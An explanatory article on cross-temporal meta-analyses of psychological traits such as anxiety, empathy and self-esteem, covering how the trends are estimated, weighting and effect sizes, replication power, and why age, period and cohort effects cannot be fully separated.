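# Cross-temporal meta-analyses of psychological effects that changed over decades

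## What it means for a psychological finding to change over time

Psychologists sometimes give the same questionnaire, or run the same experiment, in different decades and get different results. A cross-temporal meta-analysis estimates this change by pooling results from one measure collected in different years. The psychologist Jean Twenge devised the method. *Talkin' About Your Generation*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes it as a comparison of people of the same age, such as college freshmen, who filled in a widely used questionnaire in different years. Researchers have applied the method to self-esteem, narcissism, empathy and several other traits, often in American students.

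Suppose 20-year-old students averaged 15 points on a 30-question anxiety test in 1955, and 20-year-old students averaged 17 on the same test in 1995. The puzzle behind all this work is that nobody can tell from those two averages alone what changed.

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire for assessing personality and mental disorder. *Changes in adolescent response patterns on the MMPI/MMPI--a across four decades* (2003) compares the answers of 10,514 adolescents tested in 1948 and 1954 with those of 1,235 adolescents from 1989, all aged 14 to 16. With samples that large, chance is unlikely to explain any sizeable difference. But adolescents themselves may have changed, the procedure may have changed, the later adolescents may have read the items differently, or the later researchers may have tested a different sort of person.

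### Four readings of a changed average

Most people would conclude that the students of 1995 really were more anxious. There are credible theoretical reasons to expect changes like this. Gergen (1973), in *Social Psychology As History*, argued that the findings of social psychology depend largely on acquired dispositions, which change with the culture. Gergen added that psychology contributes to this change, because people who learn about its findings may behave differently as a result. Greenfield (2017), in *Cultural Change Over Time*, proposed that social change drives cultural change, which then drives changes in behavior.

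Even if people did change, there are different ways for them to have done so, and researchers have standard names for three of them:

- An age effect is a difference due to how old people are when measured.
- A period effect is a difference due to the time of measurement that touches people of all ages, as a war or an economic crisis might.
- A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

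Everyone in the anxiety example is 20, so age cannot explain the gap, but period and cohort both still can. Columbia University's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* warns that a change in how researchers define an outcome or collect data can also produce what looks like a period effect.

A change in method may have affected the trends in the General Social Survey, which has tracked American public opinion since 1972. Interviewers traditionally asked the questions face to face, but in 2021, because of the pandemic, most respondents filled in a web form alone. According to *What's New in 2022*, from NORC, the organisation that runs the survey, an interviewer's presence can draw out socially desirable answers, while people on the web skip more items and break off more often. NORC therefore asks users of the 2021 and 2022 data to state that a departure from the earlier trend may reflect real change,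 the new method, or both. The pandemic could easily have changed opinions as well. In 2022 the survey assigned some households to the web and others to an interviewer as an experiment, so researchers can examine how much the method matters, which they usually can't do when comparing older data, such as from 1955 and 1995.

The meaning of a test's questions can also change while the procedure stays the same. Scientific American's *Solving the IQ Puzzle* gives the example of an examiner asking a child how a dog and a rabbit are alike. A child in 1900 would probably have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a child in 2007 would more likely say that both are mammals. The Similarities part of a standard children's intelligence test gives no credit for the hunting answer. Scores on it have risen a great deal, partly because children have become more used to sorting things into abstract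 categories when a stranger asks such a question. The average score can't show whether this is a gain in intelligence.

Personality questionnaires have the same problem. When psychologists revised the MMPI in the 1980s, they cut several outdated references, including one to the children's game "Drop the Handkerchief" (Deseret News, *Old Test Gets New Questions*). A teenager who has never heard of the game reveals little by denying an interest in it. But cutting the item changes the test, so researchers have to choose between keeping the wording the same and keeping the meaning the same. Researchers who repeat experiments face this choice too. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the report of a project that repeated published studies on a large scale, discusses how to repeat a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as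 its stimulus. A researcher repeating it now could use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the original claim, which is a theoretical question.

Finally, average scores may change because a different mix of people takes the test. Average scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell during the 1960s and kept falling in the 1970s. Turnbull (1985), in *Student Change, Program Change*, reports that a change in the test-taking group explained the first part of the fall fairly well, because schools were keeping more teenagers enrolled and a larger share of test-takers had relatively low developed ability. An average can fall in this way even if no one does worse than a similar person would have done ten years earlier. Studies in the 1970s did not find the same explanation for the later fall, so researchers attributed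 it to a mixture of "pervasive influences" in school and society. This second attribution is rather weaker than the first because it rests partly on the failure to find another explanation. The long decline therefore probably had different causes in different decades.

Two research teams may also disagree because they studied different groups of people. The Association for Psychological Science describes one such disagreement, over whether generations differ in how much control people believe they have over their lives. Twenge found that college students in 2002 were more likely than those in 1960 to believe that outside forces controlled their lives. Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan found no relation between generation and this belief among high school seniors in a large survey that began in 1976. The two comparisons cover different groups and years, so both could be correct.

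Several of these changes can happen at once, and they can move the average in opposite directions. If students in general became more anxious while colleges began admitting calmer ones, average anxiety among college students might stay the same, so a steady average doesn't prove that nothing changed.

### Mean, standard deviation, effect size and meta-analysis

The rest of the subject needs four pieces of arithmetic.

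The mean is the ordinary average. If five students score 9, 13, 15, 17 and 21, their scores add up to 75, and the mean is 75 / 5 = 15.

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The five students lie 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6 points away from 15. Squaring those distances gives 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36, which average 16, and the square root of 16 is 4. So the standard deviation is 4 points. (Researchers who want to estimate the spread in a whole population from a sample divide by one less than the number of people. That gives about 4.5 here, and makes almost no difference in a large sample.)

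The effect size d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. If students' mean score was 15 in 1955 and 17 in 1995, and the standard deviation was 4, d is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student of 1995 then scores higher than about 69% of the students of 1955. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare tests that use different scales, but the result depends on which standard deviation they use. If the 1995 scores had a standard deviation of 5, dividing by that instead would give a d of 0.4 from the same means, so a reader needs to know which one the researcher chose.

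Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose three studies with 200, 100 and 50 participants find effects of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The plain average is 0.33. Weighting each study by its number of participants gives (200 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.60) / 350, or about 0.23, which is lower because the largest study found the smallest effect. A cross-temporal meta-analysis also tests whether the results rise or fall with the year of data collection. It treats the year as a moderator, a feature of a study that is related to the size of its result.

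### The level of a score and the size of an effect

The claims "narcissism has risen" and "conformity has fallen" usually rest on different kinds of numbers. Researchers compare levels when they compare average scores from two years on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), a questionnaire that usually has 40 forced-choice pairs. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer, and researchers are interested in an effect, the difference between how people answer alone and how they answer under group pressure.

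Levels and effects can change independently. Suppose that in the first decade people make errors on 2% of line judgments when alone and on 32% under group pressure, an effect of 30 percentage points. Decades later, the figures are 10% and 40%. Someone who looked only at errors under pressure would see an increase of a quarter and report a rise in conformity. But people also make more errors alone, perhaps because the lines are harder to see, and the effect of the group is still 30 points.

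The great advantage of an experiment with its own comparison group is that anything that raises errors equally in both conditions cancels out when the researcher subtracts one condition's errors from the other's. An average questionnaire score has no second condition to subtract, so any change in wording, setting or recruitment directly affects it.

This protection is only partial, because it doesn't cover changes that affect one condition alone, such as less convincing actors in the group. d can also change because the standard deviation changes. If group pressure adds an average of 4 errors per person in both decades, but people come to differ more from one another and the standard deviation rises from 4 errors to 5, d falls from 1.0 to 0.8. It is therefore worth checking the raw difference before concluding that an effect has weakened.

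### Why one replication decades later cannot settle the matter

Running an old experiment again may not show whether the effect has changed, because both results carry sampling error, the chance difference between what a sample of people does and what the whole population would do.

Suppose an experiment with 40 people in each of two groups finds a d of 0.60, and a repeat forty years later with groups of the same size finds 0.30. The first result is statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce one so large) and the second isn't. The drop is still too uncertain to show that the effect has faded, because its uncertainty combines the uncertainties of both studies. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.33 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with an effect that vanished, stayed the same, or even grew.

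Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, worked out how bad this problem is in general. Call the two observed effects T1 and T2, and their error variances v1 and v2. The standard test of whether the underlying effects differ computes

Q = (T1 − T2)² / (v1 + v2)

and declares a difference when Q exceeds 3.84. In the example above, Q is only about 0.9. The v2 in the denominator is what does the damage, since the original experimenter, who was testing an effect against zero, had only v1 to contend with.

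Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and psychologists commonly regard 80% as adequate. If an original study had 80% power to detect its effect and the replication is the same size, a test for a difference between them has at most 51% power, even if the effect has disappeared completely. For that test to reach 80% power, the original would have needed 98%, which few studies from the 1950s can have had. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the effect has halved, the power is about 17% with a replication of the original size and 29% with an infinitely large one, because a larger replication doesn't make the original estimate more precise.

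Failing to find a difference between an original study and a later one does not show that the effect is stable. Stability needs a separate test, and according to Hedges and Schauer, that test has at most about 32% power when the original study had 80% power and the two studies are the same size.

Besides noise, publication bias can make a stable effect appear to decline. Journals have long preferred statistically significant results. With 40 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed d is about 0.45 or more. If the true effect is 0.30, every significant result in the expected direction overstates it by about half or more. A careful replication decades later will tend to find an effect near 0.30, so the comparison will suggest a decline even though the true effect never changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being large are partly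 due to chance, so replications tend to find smaller effects.

The 2026 replication project retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, mostly with samples large enough to be almost certain of detecting the original effect. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a fall in d from about 0.5 to about 0.2. Less than two decades is a short time for human nature to change so much. The project also found no significant relation between a paper's year of publication and its chance of replicating, although older findings should do worse if social change is responsible. Ten years of papers provide only a weak test, but the result doesn't support social change as the main explanation.

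Greenfield argues that a failed replication may reflect social change and need not discredit the original study. This is surely true of some studies, but the argument can excuse any failure unless the theory predicts beforehand which effects should change and in which direction. Greenfield does set out to make such predictions. Appeals to sampling error raise a similar worry. Spence and Stanley had argued in a series of articles that psychologists make too much of single failed replications, and *Realistic Expectations for Replications* replied that expecting too little of a replication is as bad a mistake as expecting too much.

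A long series of studies is better evidence of change than a pair, because chance errors tend to average out over many samples and are unlikely to produce a steady trend across four decades. Publication bias does not average out in the same way. If the early studies were small and journals printed only the striking ones, the effect can appear to shrink across the whole series even if people have not changed.

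The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers replace them with new releases within months, so a finding about one release can be out of date before anyone has repeated the study. When two successive releases score differently on the same test, the models themselves may differ, but the testing procedure may also have changed, or the items may no longer measure the same thing.

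## How a cross-temporal meta-analysis estimates a trend

Researchers who use a personality questionnaire usually report their participants' average score, even if they are studying something else. After a few decades the journals contain hundreds of these averages. A cross-temporal meta-analysis collects them, assigns each one a date and fits a line through them. The analyst has to make several choices, and some of them affect how large the trend looks.

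### Collecting and dating the samples

The analyst first needs a scale that many researchers have used for a long time without changing it much. Booth, Sharma and Leader (2015), in *The age of anxiety?*, chose the State–Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which appeared in 1970. Its trait scale has 20 items about how anxious people generally are, and scores run from 20 to 80. They searched English-language journals, got more than 8,000 hits, and ended up with 1,703 usable samples containing over 205,000 people from 57 countries.

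The samples also need to be similar to one another. If the early participants were 19 and the later ones were 40, the slope would partly be an age effect. Twenge therefore used only undergraduates in conventional four-year programs. This also reduces the scatter between samples, but the results apply only to undergraduates. Booth and colleagues accepted more scatter and included adults of all kinds except those with an obvious reason to be anxious, such as patients waiting for a diagnosis. They also left out pregnant women, because their demographic makeup changed over the period and might have produced a trend by itself.

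Even popular scales rarely stay the same for forty years. The STAI's developers replaced six of its 20 items in 1983, partly to separate anxiety from depression better. Anxiety rose only on the newer form in the American data, but only on the older form in the 53 countries other than the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It is hard to think of a change in people that would produce this pattern, so the items, or the kinds of researchers who used each form, probably contributed.

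Each sample then needs a date. Many papers don't mention when the researchers collected their data, so Twenge's convention is to subtract two years from the publication year. Yan, Gao and Shi (2026) still follow it in *Secular temporal shifts in alexithymia among Chinese college students (2003–2024)*. (Alexithymia is difficulty in recognizing and describing one's own feelings.) The rule is crude but has little effect on the estimated slope. If the true delay is always three years, every date is wrong by one year and the slope stays the same. If the delay grew from two years to four over four decades of publications, the data span 38 years instead of 40, and the estimated slope is about 5% too low. Misdating matters more for sudden events, since a one-year error can put a sample on the wrong side of a pandemic.

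### Fitting and weighting the line

Suppose four samples of 100 students average 38, 40, 39 and 43 points in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. The analyst fits the line

average score = a + B × year

where B is the slope, the change in points per year. Least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared distances from the averages, gives B = 0.14. Over 30 years that comes to 4.2 points. If individual students have a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.42. Booth and colleagues make the same conversion: their worldwide slope was 0.073 points a year, or about 2.9 points over 40 years, and dividing by the average standard deviation within samples gave a d of 0.34.

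The averages also have to be weighted, and Booth and colleagues weight each one by its sample size. If the sample from 2000 had 1,000 students instead of 100, it would count ten times as much as each of the others, and B would go up from 0.14 to 0.17.

The main alternative to weighting by sample size is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each average a weight of N/SD², where N is the number of people and SD is the standard deviation of their individual scores. This is the inverse of the average's variance, the square of its typical chance error. If all the samples have the same standard deviation, this amounts to weighting by size. But if two samples of 200 people have standard deviations of 10 and 5, weighting by size counts them equally, while inverse-variance weighting counts the second four times as much because its average is more precise. Some papers report an average without a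 standard deviation, so the analyst has to drop them or guess the missing value. A subtler problem can arise when most people score near the bottom of a scale. Low averages then tend to come with small standard deviations, so inverse-variance weighting gives them more weight.

Both schemes can give one very large sample too much influence. Booth and colleagues removed a sample of 11,336 people from the worldwide analysis because its weight could distort the estimated effect of time, although they report that including it would not have changed the results. A sample that large gives a very precise average for the people in it, but they may all come from one unusual university or town.

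A random-effects model deals with this by assuming that studies differ for real reasons as well as by chance. It estimates the variance of these real differences, called τ² (tau squared), and adds it to the variance of every average, so that each weight becomes

1 / (SD²/N + τ²)

Yan and colleagues used this model for total scores on a 20-item alexithymia questionnaire and found a τ² of 17.86. The square root is about 4.2, so the true averages of different studies typically lay about 4 points from the overall average. If τ² were that large in the four-sample example, the sample of 1,000 would get only about 5% more weight than a sample of 100, and the slope would be almost back to 0.14.

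When studies disagree, ordinary weighted regression widens the confidence interval, because it estimates the leftover scatter from the data. But it still gives very large samples very large weights.

Random-effects weights are better when studies differ this much, because sampling more people on one campus adds little information about the others. Using these weights, Yan and colleagues estimated that alexithymia rose by 0.28 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44), or about 6 points from 2003 to 2024 on a scale from 20 to 100.

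### The rise in anxiety and other trends

Booth and colleagues took their title from Twenge's *The age of anxiety?* (2000), which covers 1952 to 1993. Twenge analyzed American college students and children separately, and anxiety rose by almost one standard deviation in both groups. She estimated that birth cohort explained about 20% of the variance. A rise of one full standard deviation would put the average student of 1993 above about 84% of the students of 1952. Because the STAI appeared only in 1970, data for the earlier decades had to come from other questionnaires. A point on one questionnaire is not equivalent to a point on another, so the analyst must run a separate regression for each before comparing the results as values of d.

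The later analysis by Booth and colleagues also found a rise among American undergraduates, but a much slower one. Their d of 0.38 over forty years is a little under 0.1 per decade, compared with more than 0.2 per decade in Twenge's analysis. The two studies cover different years and partly different scales, so both estimates could be about right. The rise may not extend beyond American students. American samples of non-students showed no clear rise (d = 0.10), and British samples showed a fall (d = −0.50), though the British result rests on only 147 samples and is less certain.

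Researchers have used the method on many other traits. *Birth cohort changes in extraversion* (Twenge, 2001) examined how outgoing students were, and *Age and birth cohort differences in self-esteem* (Twenge and Campbell, 2001) examined how highly students and children thought of themselves. *It's Beyond My Control* (Twenge, Zhang and Im, 2004) reported the growing belief in outside forces mentioned earlier, which psychologists measure with "locus of control" scales. *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011) examined empathy, and Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues updated that analysis in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (2024). *Decline of Extraversion in Japan* (Akimoto and Ogihara) provides a comparison from another country.

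| Trait | Source | People and years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Twenge | 16,846 American students, 1966–1993 | Rose; averages correlated at least 0.6 with year |
| Extraversion | Akimoto and Ogihara | 48,905 people in Japan, 2010–2021 | Fell |
| Self-esteem | Twenge and Campbell | College students, 1968–1994 | Rose substantially |
| Self-esteem | Twenge and Campbell | Children, from 1965 | Fell until 1979, then rose |
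| Belief in outside control | Twenge and colleagues | American students and children, 1960–2002 | Rose by about 0.80 standard deviations |
| Empathy | *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* | 13,737 American students, 1979–2009 | Fell on two of four subscales |
| Empathy | Konrath and colleagues | American youth, 1979–2018 | Rose again after the earlier fall |

The empathy result shows the risk of extending a trend line beyond the data. The 2011 analysis used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with four subscales. Scores fell on empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble) and perspective taking (trying to see things from another person's point of view). Scores did not change significantly on the other two, which measure absorption in fiction and distress at other people's emergencies.

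A press release that NonProfit PRO republished describes the students of 2009 as scoring 40% lower than those of the late 1970s. But in the data plotted in Language Log's *Psycho kids today*, average empathic concern fell from about 3.9 to about 3.5, a drop of roughly 10%. A 40% drop would have taken it to 2.3. A change can be fairly large compared with the differences between students and still be only a few tenths of a point on the scale, so a percentage is not much use unless the writer explains what it is a percentage of.

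Konrath and colleagues later added data up to 2018 and found that the trend had reversed. A cubic curve, which can change direction twice, described the results. Both subscales had risen since about 2008, almost to the levels of the 1970s according to the press release. The update used three datasets, two of them nationally representative, and their patterns were broadly consistent, so an unusual set of campuses is less likely to explain the reversal. The original finding may well have been correct for the years it covered, but headlines about "the end of empathy" mistakenly treated it as a permanent decline.

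### Which standard deviation to divide by

Converting a slope to d can greatly exaggerate a trend if the analyst divides by the standard deviation of sample averages instead of individual scores. The analyst's spreadsheet contains one average per sample, and these averages vary much less than individual scores because high and low scorers in the same sample cancel out. Suppose scores rise by 0.05 points a year for 24 years, a total of 1.2 points. If individual students' scores have a standard deviation of 6, d is 0.2, which is small. If the sample averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, dividing by that gives a d of 0.8, four times as large.

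Correlations have the same problem. An ecological correlation is computed on group means and can be far larger than the correlation among individuals. If the samples in this example are spread evenly over the 24 years, the correlation between year and average score is about 0.23, but the correlation between year and an individual student's score is only about 0.06. Twenge's correlations of 0.6 or more for extraversion are ecological, so they show that the averages stayed fairly close to a rising line, but not how much the students of 1993 differed from those of 1966.

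Trzesniewski and Donnellan raised this objection against the literature on generations. Twenge and Campbell replied in *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* (2010) that it doesn't apply, because they compute their effect sizes with the individual-level standard deviation. This is a good answer for d. In the example above, an analyst who divides by 6 gets the correct value, 0.2.

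Researchers can avoid the problem if they have each person's answers. In *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, including Twenge (2026), analyzed personality data from 773,714 individuals over 30 years. But for the 1950s and 1960s, often only published averages survive.

### Where the 20% comes from

The claim that birth cohort explains about 20% of the variance in anxiety needs a separate check. *Secular Trends and Personality* (2010) repeats the figure for both neuroticism and extraversion. The claim seems to mean that a fifth of the variation in anxiety among all the students tested between 1952 and 1993 is associated with the year of testing.

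There is a standard formula for turning a difference between two equally large groups into a correlation:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

With d = 1, r is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and its square is 0.20, which matches the 20%. For locus of control, Twenge and colleagues reported a change of 0.80 standard deviations and 14% of the variance, and the formula gives 13.8%. The published percentages therefore seem to come from this formula.

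But the formula assumes that half the people come from the first year and half from the last. Real samples come from all the years, and in most of the middle years the average score is much less than half a standard deviation from the overall average. If people are spread evenly across the years and average scores rise by one standard deviation in total, the variance due to year is 1/12 of the variance within a year. Its share of the total variance is (1/12) / (1 + 1/12), or about 8%. The equivalent figure for locus of control is about 5%.

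The 20% figure is fair for a comparison between the students of 1952 and those of 1993, but too high if it refers to all the students in between. The trend is a rise of one standard deviation in either case, and for most purposes that is the more useful number.

### Missing averages, thin years and heterogeneity

Samples drop out of the analysis when researchers report only how anxiety correlates with something else and not its average. This biases the slope only if the missing averages differ from the published ones in a way that changes over time. Publication bias should also be weaker here than for experimental effects, since journals rarely reject a paper because its participants had average levels of anxiety. Twenge and colleagues took their locus of control data from dissertations, which reduces the risk further. Yan and colleagues found no sign of publication bias with a standard test,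 but they add that the test can easily miss subtle bias when studies differ as much as theirs do.

Uneven coverage of the years is a more serious problem. The slope depends most on the samples at the two ends of the period, and there are often few from the early years. In the four-sample example, removing the sample from 2000 cuts the slope from 0.14 to 0.05. Booth and colleagues make this criticism of an analysis that used only 14 samples to study American adolescents' mental health between 1951 and 2002. Analysts can check whether the result depends on any one sample by repeating the calculation with each left out in turn, as Yan and colleagues did, but this can't supply data for a decade in which hardly anyone used the scale.

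Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. Yan and colleagues report that it made up over 99% of the variation between their studies. Even modest differences between campuses can produce a percentage this high, because the studies averaged about 1,000 students each and chance error is small in samples that large. The standard deviation of the true averages is more informative. It was about 4 points, compared with a trend of about 6 points over two decades, so two campuses in the same year could easily differ by as much as 2003 differed from 2024.

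Such differences add noise, which averages out over enough studies. They create a false trend only if they correlate with time, for example if selective universities supplied most of the early samples and less selective ones most of the later samples. Researchers usually control for whatever the papers report, such as the proportion of women, and repeat the analysis within narrower groups. This is how Booth and colleagues found that the American rise in anxiety was confined to students. But as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, many papers don't say enough about how they recruited participants for researchers to control for recruitment.

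The trend may also not be linear. When Yan and colleagues allowed for a separate jump in 2023 and 2024, after the pandemic, they estimated it at 3.2 points. The yearly slope fell from 0.28 to 0.17, and its confidence interval now just included zero. Much of the apparent gradual rise may have been this late jump, although two years of data are limited evidence. Better statistics also can't determine whether a trend comes from differences between cohorts or between periods, and in simulations with known answers the method often gets the size of cohort effects wrong.

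### Comparing the trend with social indicators

To help explain a trend, researchers can correlate the samples' average scores with national statistics such as the divorce rate. They use the statistic for the year of each sample, or for some years earlier if the effect should take time to appear. Twenge did this for anxiety among American students and found that it followed social conditions more closely than economic ones. She suggested that weaker social ties and threats such as crime were responsible.

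Any two things that move steadily in the same direction will correlate, even if they have nothing to do with each other. If anxiety and divorce both rise in a straight line for thirty years, they will correlate perfectly, and anxiety will correlate perfectly with anything else that rose in a straight line over the same period.

Yan and colleagues compared difficulty in describing feelings with several Chinese statistics from three years earlier. The year of data collection alone explained 21% of the real differences between studies, as did internet use alone. GDP explained 26%, house prices 30% and unemployment 62%. It isn't obvious why expensive housing should make it harder for students to describe their feelings. The five indicators they examined were so closely correlated that they could not put them all into one model.

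When Yan and colleagues included year, GDP, unemployment and the proportion of women in the same model, the coefficient for year went from +0.33 points a year to −0.72. Taken literally, this means that students would have become better at describing their feelings if the economy had not grown. The data contain almost no information about that, because the economy grew over the same years. The coefficient for GDP was 0.14 points per trillion yuan, so GDP growth of 5 trillion yuan a year would add 0.70 points a year and nearly cancel the −0.72. Yan and colleagues rightly do not treat the negative coefficient as a finding.

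One remedy is to remove the straight-line trend from both series and see whether the remaining ups and downs match. If divorce makes students anxious, anxiety should rise fastest after the divorce rate has risen fastest. This is a much fairer test, but it discards most of the movement in the data, and what remains may be too noisy to use. Another remedy is to compare countries whose economies developed differently. Booth and colleagues did this and found no simple relation between a country's economic development and its change in anxiety.

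A trend that reverses is easier to explain than one that only rises, because fewer explanations fit. The original empathy study suggested changes in media and technology among the possible causes of the decline. Students kept using more new technology after 2008 while their empathy recovered, so technology in general can't fully explain the trend. Konrath and colleagues also ruled out unemployment and other economic variables as a main cause, even though empathy began to recover around the start of the Great Recession. They found that empathy was higher when loneliness was higher, and Konrath suggests that young people may respond to the loneliness around them with more care. The link with loneliness is again a correlation between averages, so it doesn't show that lonelier students were more empathic.

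## Why age, historical period and birth cohort cannot be fully separated

Researchers cannot tell from a trend among students, even one estimated perfectly, whether people of all ages changed (a period effect) or only those born later are different (a cohort effect). The distinction matters in practice because an employer who redesigns jobs to suit a new generation of staff may be wasting money if older staff now want the same things.

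Researchers have tried to separate age, period and cohort effects for more than a century. No statistical method can do it without outside assumptions, because the three are tied together:

birth year = year of measurement − age

### What a same-age comparison measures

Call a person's age A, the year of measurement P and the birth year C. Suppose each has a straight-line effect on the average score:

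average score = m + aA + pP + cC

Here m is a constant, a is the change in points per year of age, p the change per calendar year and c the change per year of birth. Since C = P − A, the same equation can take a shorter form:

average score = m + (a − c)A + (p + c)P

A study of 20-year-olds holds A fixed, so only the last term can change, and the slope over the years is p + c. Suppose 20-year-olds average 15 points in 1980, 17 in 2000 and 19 in 2020. The slope is 0.1 points a year. But these people were born in 1960, 1980 and 2000, so year of birth rises in step with year of testing. The slope could come entirely from period (p = 0.1, c = 0) or entirely from cohort (p = 0, c = 0.1). It could also be that p is 0.3 and c is −0.2, in which case the cohort effect lowers scores with each later year of birth while the period effect raises everyone's scores.

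Testing more 20-year-olds only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, therefore class this as a problem of identification rather than sampling, meaning it would remain even with an infinite sample.

Restricting a meta-analysis to students removes most of the age effect, but some may remain, because undergraduates range from about 18 to 22 and personality changes somewhat during a degree. If the average age of the samples rose by a year over the decades, the trend would include one year of the age effect (a), which is usually small. The larger problem is that the restriction does not separate the period effect (p) from the cohort effect (c).

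### Twenge's position

Twenge accepts that comparing students of the same age in different years cannot settle whether a change is generational, but has argued that a cohort effect is often the more likely explanation. She reasons that traits are fairly stable after young adulthood, so the times should mostly affect young people. For narcissism, she also cites older adults' lower scores.

The second point doesn't help much. The gap between older and younger people tested in the same year is a − c per year of age, so aging alone could produce it. The first point is stronger, but stability is a matter of degree. *Longitudinal trajectories in Guilford-Zimmerman temperament survey data* (Terracciano, McCrae and Costa, 2006) used data on 2,359 people aged 17 to 98, which the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging collected between 1958 and 2002. Average scores changed by about half a standard deviation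 across adulthood. That is slow, but if people can still change after 20, the period they live in can presumably still change them.

Twenge suggested in a 2017 book that the distinction between period and cohort effects may not always matter much in practice, because both indicate cultural change. This seems right if the claim is only that students now score differently from students in the past, but it doesn't support a claim about what a generation is like. *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* makes that stronger claim when it treats trends among high school students as further evidence for "Generation Me".

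### Does the method at least measure the time trend?

Critics of cross-temporal meta-analysis have challenged the weaker claim too, using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random samples from an invented population whose true values are known. They simulated one sample a year for 25 or 50 years, with 200 or 400 people in each. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, and the average rose by 0.001 to 0.05 standard deviations a year. The critics then fitted a line and computed d using Twenge's method. They did not simulate period and cohort effects separately, so they were estimating the combined effect, p + c.

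When the standard deviation was 0.5, the method typically estimated a change about twice as large as what the researchers counted as the true change, and in the worst case more than eight times as large. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate was usually about right, and with 1.5 it was often about a third too low. The researchers concluded that psychologists should be highly skeptical of the whole method.

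Most of the error, however, comes from a mismatch of units. To get the "true" change, the researchers multiplied the yearly change in standard deviations by the number of years and by the standard deviation, which gives a change in points. But d is a change in standard deviations, so dividing it by this figure gives roughly 1/SD even if the method works perfectly. For the three populations, 1/SD is 2, 1 and 0.67. In the simulations with 50 samples of 200 people, the ratios were nearly all close to 1.94, 0.97 and 0.65.

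In the population with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean rose by 0.05 standard deviations a year. Fifty annual samples span 49 yearly increases, so the correct d is 2.45. The method's estimate of 2.43 was only 0.02 too low, but the researchers compared it with 1.25 and recorded an overestimate of 94%.

The eightfold error comes from a case where the population rose by only 0.024 standard deviations in total and the method estimated 0.105. That estimate is too high in any units, but with 25 samples of 200 people, chance can easily move it by 0.08. Almost any error is large as a ratio when the true change is close to zero.

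The simulation does little to weaken claims of a time trend alone. It suggests that the method recovers p + c well when every sample is drawn at random from the same population. Real samples do not meet this condition, which is a better reason to doubt those claims. The problem with claims of a cohort effect is in the equation, and it would remain even if the method had performed perfectly in the simulation.

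### More ages and longer follow-up

An obvious remedy is to test people of several ages in each year. Suppose researchers add 40-year-olds to the earlier example and find these averages:

| Year | Aged 20 | Aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 15 | 13 |
| 2000 | 17 | 15 |
| 2020 | 19 | 17 |

People born in 1960 score 15 at both age 20 and age 40, while people born in 1980 score 17 at both ages. A pure cohort effect would fit all six averages, but a combination of period and age effects with no cohort effect would fit them equally well. Historical change might raise everyone's score by 0.1 points a year while aging lowers it by 0.1 points a year. Between ages 20 and 40, people born in 1960 would then gain 2 points from historical change and lose 2 from aging, so their score would stay at 15.

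The extra ages let researchers estimate a − c as well as p + c. Before, a could take any value regardless of p and c. Now each value of a goes with exactly one value of p and one of c, but there are still infinitely many such combinations.

Following the same people over time doesn't remove the ambiguity either. A person's birth year is fixed, so cohort can't explain why that person changed, but nobody can grow a year older without a calendar year passing. A panel study therefore measures a + p. This is just the sum of a − c and p + c, so for the straight-line effects it adds nothing to what repeated surveys of several ages already provide. (A panel has other advantages, of course, since a change in who takes part is less of a threat when the participants are the same people.)

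The psychologist Julia Rohrer, writing in the LIFE Newsletter (2025), shows how misleading these comparisons can be. Rohrer simulated an outcome that rises by 0.4 points per year of age, falls by 0.3 per calendar year and rises by 0.5 for each later year of birth. A researcher would find a rise of 0.1 per year of age by following individuals over time and a fall of 0.1 by comparing people of different ages in a single year, both far from the simulated age effect of 0.4.

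Data from more age groups are much more useful when scores bend or jump than when they change steadily. If scores peak in 2020 at every age, the cause must be a period effect, because an aging effect would appear at the same age in every cohort and a cohort effect would follow the same people as they grew older. Studies of students alone can't make this comparison. The jump in alexithymia among Chinese students in 2023 and 2024 could be an effect of the pandemic on everyone or a peculiarity of people born shortly after 2000, and only data from other age groups could distinguish the two.

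Researchers can identify how the effects of age, period and cohort each depart from a straight line, but the slope of each line remains ambiguous. Even identifying these departures requires assuming that the three don't interact. A pandemic that upset teenagers far more than their grandparents would violate this assumption.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

To separate the three effects further, researchers have to use knowledge from outside the data, for example by measuring the mechanisms behind one of the effects. If period affected life satisfaction only through unemployment, national income and the tone of the news, then measuring all three would reveal the period effect, and the age and cohort effects would follow from it. But a researcher who misses one mechanism gets the age, period and cohort effects all wrong.

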